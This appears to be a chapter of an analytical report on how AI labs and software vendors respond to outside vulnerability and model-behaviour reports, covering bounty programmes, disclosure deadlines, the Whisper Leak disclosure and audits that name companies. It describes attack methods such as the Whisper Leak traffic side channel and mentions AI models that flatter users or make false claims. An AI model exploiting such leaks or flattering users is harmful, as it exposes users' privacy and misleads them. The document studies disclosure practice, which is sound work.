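The number of reports has grown rapidly in some places because language models can write a convincing one in seconds. The curl project opened a bug bounty in 2019 and for years confirmed more than 15% of submissions as vulnerabilities. In 2025, according to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, the share fell below 5%. Many reports described nonexistent functions and crashes that had not happened. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026) adds that seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of that month.

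Junk reports then largely disappeared, but the workload still grew. In spring 2026, according to *The pressure*, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg considered their quality higher than ever. The share of reports that were confirmed had also risen above its 2024 level, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) records about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. Good reports take longer to process than bad ones, so accurate reports in large numbers can delay answers as much as invented ones.

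Other projects are receiving many reports of the same finding. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. A patch to the kernel's documentation for bug reporters, on the Linux kernel mailing list, tells people to treat any bug they found with AI help as already public. Duplicates also weaken the case for waiting for a second complaint, because two reports from people who used the same model aren't independent, so the second adds little evidence that the first is right.

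Junk reports and real findings have both increased at Standoff, a Russian bounty platform. Kommersant's *Баги от ума* (2026) reports that Standoff received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. It accepted 4,700 of them, 48% more than in the same months a year earlier. If the 2025 reports arrived evenly through the year, the accepted share fell from about half to about a quarter. Yet confirmed critical and high-severity flaws rose from 792 to 1,334. A platform that ignored more reports because the accepted share had fallen would have missed many of these flaws.

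Some organisations have responded by halting submissions or rewards. HackerOne stopped taking new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, on 27 March. It said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted, according to Root.cz's *Vývojáři jsou zahlcení*. Kommersant reports that Intel ended cash rewards in September and that Google paused its reward programme for open-source software in October, citing automated reports that were overwhelmingly invalid. Google's pause is the most relevant here because Google is an AI developer and has far more money than curl.

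Ignoring a report takes less effort than answering it. In a May mailing-list exchange, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) wrote that many projects now discard AI-generated submissions, sending them "straight to the bit bucket", and that most maintainers had probably stopped telling people their reports were invalid. He was giving his impression and cited no count. Stenberg disagrees, saying curl can't ignore reports that point to real problems.

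Most of this testimony comes from small teams that maintain free software. An AI lab has paid staff and can use its own models to sort reports, although Bachmeyer warns that a model may discard a genuine one. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague of HackerOne says valid reports of AI vulnerabilities have risen by 222%. Without figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's queues, we can only infer how far the flood of reports explains their slow answers.

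### Teams, release dates, lawyers and rivals

Labs send security flaws and model behaviour to different teams, as their published exclusions show, whereas the decision rule treats a lab as a single person with one budget. Suppose a report has a 5% chance of being right and concerns a fault that would cost the lab $500,000. The expected gain from investigating is $25,000, so a $20,000 investigation is worthwhile for the lab as a whole. But if two teams are each responsible for half of the loss, each expects to gain only $12,500, which is less than the investigation would cost, so each has a reason to leave the report to the other.

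The labs' policies document the separate channels, but their effect on decisions is an inference. A related failure occurred in the Hugging Face case, where the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know what another OpenAI team had seen in May. Researchers add to the confusion when they choose the wrong channel. Stenberg says that both AI tools and people are bad at distinguishing an ordinary bug from a vulnerability.

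A lab may set concerns aside to keep a release on schedule. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by DT Next. The employees said no extra security measures followed. The newspaper saw messages in which staff raised their concerns.

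These warnings suggest a much larger c than an engineer's wages, though they came from inside the company and so don't show how executives treat an outsider's report. If checking a report means delaying a launch that would earn $1 million a day, one day's delay costs twice the $500,000 loss in the first example. The lab would then refuse to delay the launch even if it knew the report was right. Engineers can often investigate without delaying anything, so this pressure should matter most when the inquiry needs the same people as the launch, or when the only safe response is to postpone the launch.

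OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company had internal channels for safety concerns and had slowed some development. The company had also just decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. So staff warnings can stop a release at OpenAI, at least after an incident that drew worldwide attention.

Former staff most often attribute the hurry to competition. In *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, five people describe complaints to OpenAI's leaders and board that began before ChatGPT's launch. Some employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

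OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security. One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure work in August. The accounts are good evidence of competitive pressure on security in general. This pressure could plausibly also slow responses to outside researchers, but none of the five people is quoted describing such a case.

Competition can also push a lab to investigate. A programmer who finds Claude Code or Codex getting worse can switch to the other the same afternoon. This gives the labs a strong commercial reason to take complaints about coding tools seriously, and both OpenAI and Anthropic eventually published detailed explanations of such complaints. But customers won't leave over a fault they can't see, such as a gap in an audit log. If this reasoning is right, competition speeds up work on faults that customers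 notice and slows work on the rest.

Legal caution is the least documented of these motives. A written confirmation that a model leaked someone's data could become evidence in a lawsuit, show when the company knew, and start a reporting deadline, so a careful lawyer would prefer a short reply that admits nothing. OpenAI told Uzonyi he could say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. That instruction is consistent with legal caution, but equally consistent with OpenAI's stated reason, that its analysis was not finished. Neither the *Times* nor Reuters quotes an employee who blames lawyers for a slow or vague answer, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published long accounts of their own mistakes. Legal caution may affect what a lab writes to someone who reports a problem more than what it publishes once it has the facts.

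### Why a polite, empty reply is cheap

A lab may benefit from thanking a reporter and saying it is looking into the matter, even if no one reads the report. A standard message costs a few cents to send and may prevent some bad publicity. Suppose a reporter who hears nothing has a 10% chance of publishing a complaint that costs the lab $15,000. The expected cost of silence is $1,500, so a message that halves that chance saves the lab an average of $750.

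The reporter learns little from a generic acknowledgement, because a lab can send one just as easily whether or not it is investigating. Economists call this "cheap talk". A reply is informative if a lab would struggle to write it without investigating. For example, "We ran your prompt 300 times on this version and saw no fault" is hard to write honestly without doing the runs. Naming the server that handled the reporter's request is also hard without looking into the report. An automatic receipt is still useful, but it shouldn't count as the start of an investigation.

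A detailed rejection also gives the recipient something to argue with. Stenberg complains of reporters who go to "extreme efforts to argue and insist" on a finding but won't help to fix anything. If a lab employee explains that a fault appeared in none of 20 attempts, the reporter may ask for 200. That request could be perfectly reasonable, but the employee can avoid the discussion by sending only a polite sentence. Stenberg's experience is with curl, so it is a guess that such arguments make AI labs' replies shorter.

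### What reporters gain

Reporters make a similar calculation. A report is worth sending if the expected reward exceeds the effort of writing it, and AI tools have cut that effort to almost nothing. In *On AI Slop vs OSS Security*, Devansh argues that money and credit for catalogued vulnerabilities encourage people to submit as many reports as possible and see what succeeds, since even a 5% success rate on 100 reports beats checking findings by hand.

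Submitting AI-generated findings without checking them shifts that work to the recipient. If each report takes two hours to check and a valid one earns $500, someone who checks 100 findings and submits the five valid ones works 200 hours for $2,500. If they submit all 100 unchecked, they still earn $2,500, but the recipient has to do the 200 hours of checking.

Money explains only part of the volume of reports. When curl stopped paying, reports fell sharply at first, though the project had changed platforms at the same time and some reporters may not have followed. The volume then rose far above its old level without any payment. HackerOne found that in the year before the bounty closed, reports to other paying open-source projects, including Ruby and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. Reputation probably matters too, and curl is a famous target. Many people who send bad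 reports also believe them. After a long discussion with one, Stenberg told ITPro that such people are often "ordinary mislead humans".

Paying by severity gives reporters a reason to exaggerate. Stenberg says that people twist minor findings into critical vulnerabilities, but that every flaw confirmed in curl over the last few years was of low or medium severity. He calls it "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem, and curl's new policy relies on this. From 26 October 2026, people are supposed to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and serious ones privately, which would be dangerous if they often mistook a serious flaw for a minor one.

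When most reports claim to be urgent, reviewers learn to ignore the claim. Honest reporters then have to make it too or risk being reviewed last. Uzonyi put "CRITICAL DATA BREACH" in a title, which could easily have looked like exaggeration, but OpenAI later gave his original report its highest priority. Academics and the press also favour dramatic results, such as the prime-number test that seemed to show GPT-4's performance collapsing.

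Good reporters can stop reporting. Shubham Shah, who co-founded the security company Assetnote, says in Help Net Security that organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports. He can't see himself continuing to send original research to programmes that treat him like someone with no record. If half the people behind the 20 real reports in the triage example gave up, only 10 of the remaining 990 reports would be real. Of the reports that passed the same screen, 8% would then be real instead of 16%, which would give engineers even more reason to distrust them.

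HackerOne reports that payouts rose by 26% in the first half of 2026, which suggests that researchers as a whole aren't leaving. Sprague expects routine findings to earn less and difficult ones to hold their value. Her company profits from a busy market, but the payout figure is firmer evidence than her forecast. Experienced researchers could be leaving slow programmes for better ones, which would fit both Shah's account and Sprague's.

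### The case for scepticism

A lab can defend closing doubtful reports without appealing to its own profits. In the triage example, engineers investigate 116 reports for $2.32 million and find 18 real faults, at about $129,000 each. Finding the last two would require investigating all 884 closed reports for $17.7 million, or $8.8 million per fault. Each fault causes $2.5 million of harm, counting everyone's losses. Closing those reports is therefore the right policy for the public as well as for the lab, although it means dismissing two people who reported real faults.

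Checking reports also takes time from people who would otherwise repair confirmed faults. In TechRadar's *AI floods security teams with findings*, Sprague writes that over a year, security teams on HackerOne's platform roughly halved the time they took to fix a critical vulnerability, while their backlog of unresolved critical ones grew nearly 29-fold. HackerOne sells help with this problem, but the figures show how a team can work faster and still leave more people waiting. Dahlman (2026), writing from a developer's perspective in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that interruptions are so disruptive that teams should reserve them for real emergencies.

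Labs have an extra reason to doubt complaints about a model's behaviour, because an unchanged model can seem worse when it happens to give several bad responses in a row. Maintainers of ordinary software can often settle a claim by running the reporter's demonstration, and GitHub now requires a working one with each submission, but a lab can seldom settle a complaint about a model's behaviour that way.

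This defence depends heavily on the cost of investigating. A request identifier may cut the engineering cost of looking up what happened from $20,000 to perhaps $500. In the example, a closed report has a 0.23% chance of being right, so checking it is worth about $1,100 to the lab, counting only the lab's own losses. At $500 per check, the lab would gain by checking every report its screen had rejected if the reporter had supplied the identifier and agreed to let staff read the conversation.

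## Comparisons: what speeds up a response

A report with a request identifier takes less work to check, so it should get a faster answer, but so far this is only a prediction. Comparing the cases in earlier chapters wouldn't test it, because each lab received a different report about a different fault. Sending the same report to many companies at about the same time and seeing what each one does is more informative.

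### Whisper Leak

Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but adds only a fixed number of bytes, so anyone watching the connection can see how long each piece is and when it arrives. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that these lengths and times often reveal the topic of a conversation. An internet provider, a government agency or someone on the same café Wi-Fi could exploit this.

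The two Microsoft researchers picked one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and had a language model write 100 versions of the question. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the recorded sizes and timings, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training. Their score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) with recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models.

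McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For 17 models, an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of those conversations with no false alarms. They warn that this figure is a long extrapolation from their test data.

They began telling providers in June 2025, with a technical description and a demonstration for those who asked. The Microsoft Security Response Center, which had handled Korman's report, helped them contact the other companies. They published in November, when the responses stood as follows:

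| Response | Company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | OpenAI | August 2025 |
| Fixed | xAI | August 2025 |
| Fixed | Mistral AI | September 2025 |
| Fixed | Microsoft, for models hosted on its Azure cloud | October 2025 |
| Declined to fix, for various reasons | Not named | By November 2025 |
| No reply after several follow-ups | Several, not named | By November 2025 |

It is unclear how many companies received the report. McDonald and Bar Or write that they notified 28 providers, but the 28 models they tested came from only 11 companies' services. Four fixes would be 14% of 28 providers or 36% of 11 companies.

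Microsoft was the last of the four to finish its repair, even though the finders worked there and its own security staff were coordinating the disclosure. One reason may be that it rated the risk as moderate. It may also have had more systems to change, since Azure hosts models from several developers.

Some of the companies that declined may have had a good reason. Google's Gemini models were less exposed, with best scores of 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova models scored 71% to 78%. Google sends its answers in larger pieces, which probably helps. But McDonald and Bar Or don't name the companies that declined or explain their reasons, so readers can't tell whether the refusals were carefully considered.

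The fixes also reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. OpenAI and Microsoft now add filler of random length to each piece. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or consider that score low enough that the attack is probably no longer practical with current techniques.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had already added similar filler to its AI products in March 2024, after other researchers demonstrated a related attack. OpenAI and Microsoft added such filler only after McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem to them directly. A direct report may therefore get a response when a publication does not. However, the two attacks differed, and a second warning may carry more weight than a first.

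Rivasseau (2026), of McGill University, reported safety problems to three labs through different channels. OpenAI replied within days to reports sent through a web form. Anthropic gave no meaningful answer through its safety mailbox before one of its researchers answered a direct email. Google did not reply to reports made through Gemini's in-app reporting tool. Because the channels differed, these results can't be used to rank the companies.

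### The Trojan Source disclosure

In *Talking Trojan* (2022), Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson studied the same kind of natural experiment in conventional software. Their Trojan Source attack uses invisible control characters in program code, so that the computer runs something different from what a human reviewer sees. It affected most compilers, code editors and code repositories at once. They used the disclosure to compare companies with non-profit organisations, and companies that handled the report themselves with those that outsourced the work.

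The finders first had to use a different channel for almost every recipient. As they describe in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), one vendor wanted a web form, another used an outside bounty platform, others preferred email, and some operating system maintainers used a private encrypted mailing list. Governments offered to help, but through another platform. Many open-source projects had no way to receive a report in confidence.

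Boucher and Anderson also warn of a potentially dangerous conflict between commercial bounty programmes and platforms that coordinate a disclosure among many vendors. Anthropic's rule against telling third parties about a flaw without its agreement shows how this could happen. A researcher who found a flaw affecting several companies, like Whisper Leak, would have to break that rule or tell the companies one at a time, leaving those not yet told exposed. FLARE-AI's option of sending one report to several developers would spare the researcher from writing separate reports, but it wouldn't change these terms.

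### Whether publication speeds up patches

Economists have studied the timing of repairs in ordinary software for two decades, mainly to find out whether vendors repair a flaw faster once the public knows about it. Under *full disclosure*, a finder publishes all the details immediately. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) describes the main worry about this practice, which is that attackers learn of the flaw before anyone can defend against it. Coordinated disclosure postpones both that risk and any pressure that publicity puts on the vendor.

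Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tried to measure that pressure. They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security information site, and CERT, a centre that passes reports between finders and vendors. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't done so already. In its usual form the model is

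h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βD + other terms)

where h₀(t) is the underlying chance on day t, D is 1 if the flaw is public and 0 if it is not, and the other terms cover such things as severity and the kind of vendor. The quantity of interest is exp(β), the factor by which publication multiplies the daily chance of a patch.

Arora and colleagues estimate that publishing a vulnerability makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. An earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), gives an increase of 137%, or a factor of 2.37. If a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch each day, half of its patches would arrive within about 34 days. At 2.37 times that rate, half would arrive within about 14 days. The 2006 version also estimates that immediate publication led vendors to release patches almost 29 days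 sooner.

Finders have reasons for choosing public or private disclosure, so flaws were not assigned to the two groups at random. For example, finders may publish because a vendor is slow, which would make publication look less effective than it is. They may also publish when they know a patch is nearly ready, which would make publication look more effective than it is.

The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data that Arora and colleagues had released, covering 2001 to 2003. Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. The author suggests that finders tended to keep the most serious flaws private, and that vendors fixed those first. After fitting his own hazard model, however, he concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in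 a later version.

That conclusion seems to reverse the model's result. The printed coefficient for private reports is positive, which in a hazard model means that a patch is more likely on any given day and the wait is shorter. The coefficient for open-source vendors is also positive, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that those vendors patch faster. By the printed figures, a privately reported flaw of average severity was 2.8 times as likely as a public one to get a patch on a given day in 2001. The ratio was 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003, the only year in which publication is associated with faster patching.

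The Shape of Code calls the fit of its own model very poor, so that model doesn't refute Arora and colleagues. But the effect they found changes direction from year to year in that model, so it is too unstable to prove that publication causes faster patches. Their study is also old. Vendors in 2001 had to persuade customers to install each patch, while an AI lab can change a model on its own servers overnight.

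### Deadlines and the time to fix

A deadline works through the threat of publication, so it may have an effect even when the finder never has to carry out the threat. In the terms of the last chapter, a firm date increases the loss that a lab avoids by acting. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is known for holding vendors to 90 days. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review that has not yet been through peer review, report that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. They set this beside other programmes:

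| How the report reached the owner of the code | Reported | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into the owner's own workflow (within 90 days) | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, selected by experts | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent, selected reports | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| syzbot, automated reports about the Linux kernel (within 90 days) | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
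| Anthropic's AI findings, reviewed first by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic's AI findings, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI system reporting through HackerOne | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Project Zero's 93% is high, but the deadline can't explain all of it. The team's researchers are skilled, they send few reports, and those reports carry Google's name. A proper test of the deadline's effect would compare these reports with similar ones the same team sent without a deadline.

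In this table, Anthropic is the reporter, waiting for code owners to respond. The owners had fixed about five times as large a share of the findings that an outside firm reviewed first as of those sent directly. Checking a report before sending it should make it more likely to be right, but Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. For instance, the reports sent directly may have been newer or less serious.

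The Zero Day Initiative has the longest record of deadlines. It buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors and allows 120 days for a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days. The median did not change noticeably in 2026, even though the number of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

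Lbath and colleagues conclude that vendors have kept meeting the 120-day deadline, but this slightly overstates vendors' compliance. In a year with a median of 119 days, half of the fixed cases took at least that long, so many probably missed the deadline. The medians also exclude unfixed flaws, which could include the slowest cases. In the latest quarter, the median was 148 days, although that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

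When the Zero Day Initiative gives vendors four months to fix a flaw, they may use all of it. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When the report credited an AI system with finding the flaw, the fix took 16 to 26 days. Chrome's engineers work on one product, while the Zero Day Initiative deals with many vendors, so the gap doesn't prove that a shorter limit would have made those vendors faster.

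Deadlines can also prompt vendors to share information. In Zero Day Initiative's *Adventures in Disclosure When Reporting Bugs Goes Wrong*, staff complain that vendors often don't tell them when a patch is available. Sometimes the staff announce that they are about to publish, and only then does the vendor reveal that it fixed the flaw the month before.

### The case against fixed deadlines

A fixed deadline allows the same time for every repair, however difficult. If McDonald and Bar Or had given everyone 90 days from 30 June 2025, the deadline would have passed on 28 September, while Microsoft was still working on its repair. Publishing then would have exposed customers who could do little to protect themselves. They waited until November, which gave a slow but willing company time to finish.

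Rushed vendors may also release a patch that only partly works. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. That figure covers fixes in general, so it doesn't show that deadlines make patches worse, but less time for testing is unlikely to help. An incomplete patch can leave users worse off than a late one if they believe they are safe and attackers can study the published details. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser attacks within hours when it started from public patches.

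Deadlines can distort a lab's priorities too. An engineer with two reports, one due to be published on Friday and one with no date, has a reason to take the first even if the second is more serious. If every reporter sets a deadline, the deadlines no longer help the lab decide which report to handle first, and it has to rush all of them or miss some deadlines.

The strongest argument for a deadline is that some companies never answer. McDonald and Bar Or followed up several times with providers that did not reply. If the researchers had promised to wait for every provider to respond, those providers' customers might still not know about the problem.

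Secrecy also protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people independently rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during a 90-day wait is only about 1.4%, so waiting adds little risk. If AI tools raised the chance to 10% a month, it would be 27% over three months. The true rate for 2026 is unknown, but in October three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that many websites use, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

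Nearly all of these objections concern a deadline for fixing the fault. A deadline for a substantive answer avoids most of them, because a lab can report within a few weeks that it has reproduced the fault, ruled it out or needs more time, without rushing a repair. The finder could then postpone publication if the lab shows progress, or keep the original date if it stays silent.

The right publication date also depends on what the model does wrong. Anyone can paste a published jailbreak into a chat window without technical skill, so early publication is riskier than for many software flaws. A reporter has little reason to keep a finding about flattery secret for 90 days, because millions of people may already have seen the behavior, an attacker gains little from the report, and a warning lets users treat the model's praise with more caution.

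### Naming companies in an audit

The best comparison involving a model's behaviour comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, audited software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii all made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test on new versions of the three products and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

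| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error rates similar to the named companies' original rates.

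The study's main weakness is that the table has no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can tell whether those companies had also improved or had started from a worse position. The study also covered only five companies, and the auditors chose which ones to name. The named companies knew which test they had failed, so they could have improved on similar photographs without improving as much elsewhere.

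Even so, naming companies has better support than the other practices as a way to change model behaviour, because the companies had to change what a model did, as they would for a complaint about flattery or false claims. The auditors gave each company a number that it could lower and that outsiders could measure again, which a complaint that an assistant "feels worse" doesn't provide. Getting the same effect on coding agents would require publishing each company's rate of false claims on a common set of tasks and repeating the test later with new tasks.

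McDonald and Bar Or did the reverse, naming the companies that fixed the leak and leaving out those that declined or stayed silent. This rewards the companies that acted and avoids directing attackers to the others, but it spares the silent companies embarrassment and leaves their customers uninformed.

### Payment and communication

Researchers who study bug bounties usually ask what attracts people to report flaws. For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* (2023), Omer Akgul and colleagues asked 56 people to list what matters to them, had 159 rate the items listed, and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. The worst problems were in communication, such as unresponsive programmes and disputes over findings.

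A survey like this can show that silence annoys people, which fits the complaints about OpenAI's queue on Bugcrowd. Akgul and colleagues didn't measure response times, so their survey isn't evidence that paying more brings a faster answer. They also heard only from people who had taken part in bounties, which leaves out anyone who was put off before taking part.

Offering rewards can even make a response less likely. A researcher writing for Tripwire, a security company, describes programmes that close credible reports without investigating them because that kind of flaw earns no reward. In some of his reports, he had said that he didn't want money and only hoped to identify the affected product. The reviewers seem to have considered whether the programme should pay, although he had asked whether the flaw was real. A lab that excludes hallucinations from its bounty could make the same mistake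 and close a report about false test results without investigating it.

Who pays the reviewers also matters, because a reviewer paid to clear a client's queue has less reason to pursue an awkward report than someone who has bought it. In an interview with TechTarget, Gorenc of the Zero Day Initiative points out that vendors pay bounty platforms to run their programmes, while his organisation buys flaws itself and so has an interest in seeing vendors patch them. The comparison clearly favours his own organisation, but it fits what Rogers and bflesch experienced on Bugcrowd.

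The fastest responses in these sources come from a company that gave all its developers access to incoming bug bounty reports, which Vaagland describes in *The Bug Bounty Effect From DevSecOops to Success*. The programme received more than 280 reports in 2020, with a median of 12 minutes to a first response and 18 minutes to triage. The averages were 2.3 and 4.5 hours, so a few reports waited much longer. One Saturday night, developers deployed a fix for a critical flaw 30 minutes after the report arrived, which Vaagland says would not have been possible without the wider access.

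This is one company's account of itself, and it includes no comparison. An AI lab would also have trouble copying it exactly, because reports can contain private conversations or working jailbreaks that most employees shouldn't see. A smaller step would be to give each product's team access to the reports about that product. Wardle's report on ChatGPT progressed only after he reached OpenAI's engineers directly. With that access, they would have seen it without his help.

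### Outside coordinators

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT had disclosed. The 2006 version of their study suggests that this was because CERT communicated better with vendors and its analysis of each flaw was useful to them. CERT may also have taken on flaws that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway. The study's adjustment for severity accounts for some of this effect, but probably not all.

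Some researchers report flaws to an organisation with legal power. In *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), a group that finds flaws in payment systems says companies outside the technology industry sometimes answered its reports with legal threats. It now reports to banking regulators, including the US Federal Reserve and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, instead of the banks. The group says this removes the legal threat and pushes the industry to fix the flaw. Regulators may also add the flaw to their compliance tests, so the repair lasts.

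For most faults in AI models, researchers have no outside coordinator like CERT, which handles reports of software flaws. California's public portal covers only critical safety incidents. METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI invited them, whereas a coordinator could take up an outsider's complaint without the lab's permission. A coordinator would also need a way to measure model behaviour. CERT could run a demonstration of a software flaw, but a coordinator asked whether Claude had got worse would need results from the old version for comparison.

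### Grading the practices

None of the seven practices below has causal support in the strict sense, because none of these studies assigned reports or companies at random. A lab could run such a trial itself. It could, for example, send half of the well-documented behaviour reports it receives to a named employee and the other half to the usual mailbox, and compare the waiting times. Until someone does, the evidence looks like this:

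| Practice | Best evidence that it speeds up a response | Kind of support | Does it transfer to model behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication or a deadline | Arora and colleagues on patch times; Project Zero's share of fixes | Correlational, and sensitive to the choice of model | Well for a deadline to answer, poorly for a deadline to fix |
| Public naming | The face-analysis audits | Correlational, with five companies and no earlier results for two | Yes, if outsiders can measure the behaviour |
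| Payment | Surveys and complaints from bug hunters | Anecdotal as regards speed | Only if the lab can define a result that graders can check |
| Named contact | Wardle's messages to OpenAI | Anecdotal | Yes, but it favours people with connections unless the lab publishes the contact |
| Structured or checked reports | Higher share of fixes for selected and reviewed reports | Correlational for checking; none for a standard form | Yes, if reports include counts and identifiers |
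| Outside coordinator | Faster patches for flaws that CERT disclosed | Correlational | Not until a coordinator can test models independently |
| Published post-mortem | Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts | Anecdotal, with no clear gain in speed | Yes, mainly for credibility |

Post-mortems have the weakest record of speeding up responses. Months after its September 2025 post-mortem, Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the lower reasoning setting in Claude Code, slightly longer than the 30 days it had needed for the earlier misrouting. The two problems were very different, so the figures don't prove that the September post-mortem was useless. Its clearest benefit was that outsiders could check part of Anthropic's explanation.

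Evidence from software applies least well to AI models where it assumes that a fix resolves the problem. Engineers who repair a faulty permission check can usually show that the old attack fails and explain why similar ones will fail too. A lab under pressure to stop an unwanted behaviour in a model can add an instruction to the system prompt or train the model on the examples the reporter sent. Either change can stop the behaviour in the reported cases while it continues in other conversations.

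A quick measure of this kind can still be useful. OpenAI's edit to GPT-4o's system prompt helped users for a day or so while engineers restored the old version. The edit would have been a poor permanent fix, but a lab without a good earlier version to restore might be tempted to settle for one like it, particularly if it had promised a fix by a set date.

Suppose a model flatters users in 4% of conversations and a reporter sends 50 examples. The lab changes the system prompt, reruns the 50 examples and sees no flattery. If the change works only on conversations like those 50, the rate elsewhere is still 4%, and a test on 300 new prompts would show flattery in about 12. So a reporter who agrees to a deadline for a fix should also ask for results on prompts that the people making the fix haven't seen.
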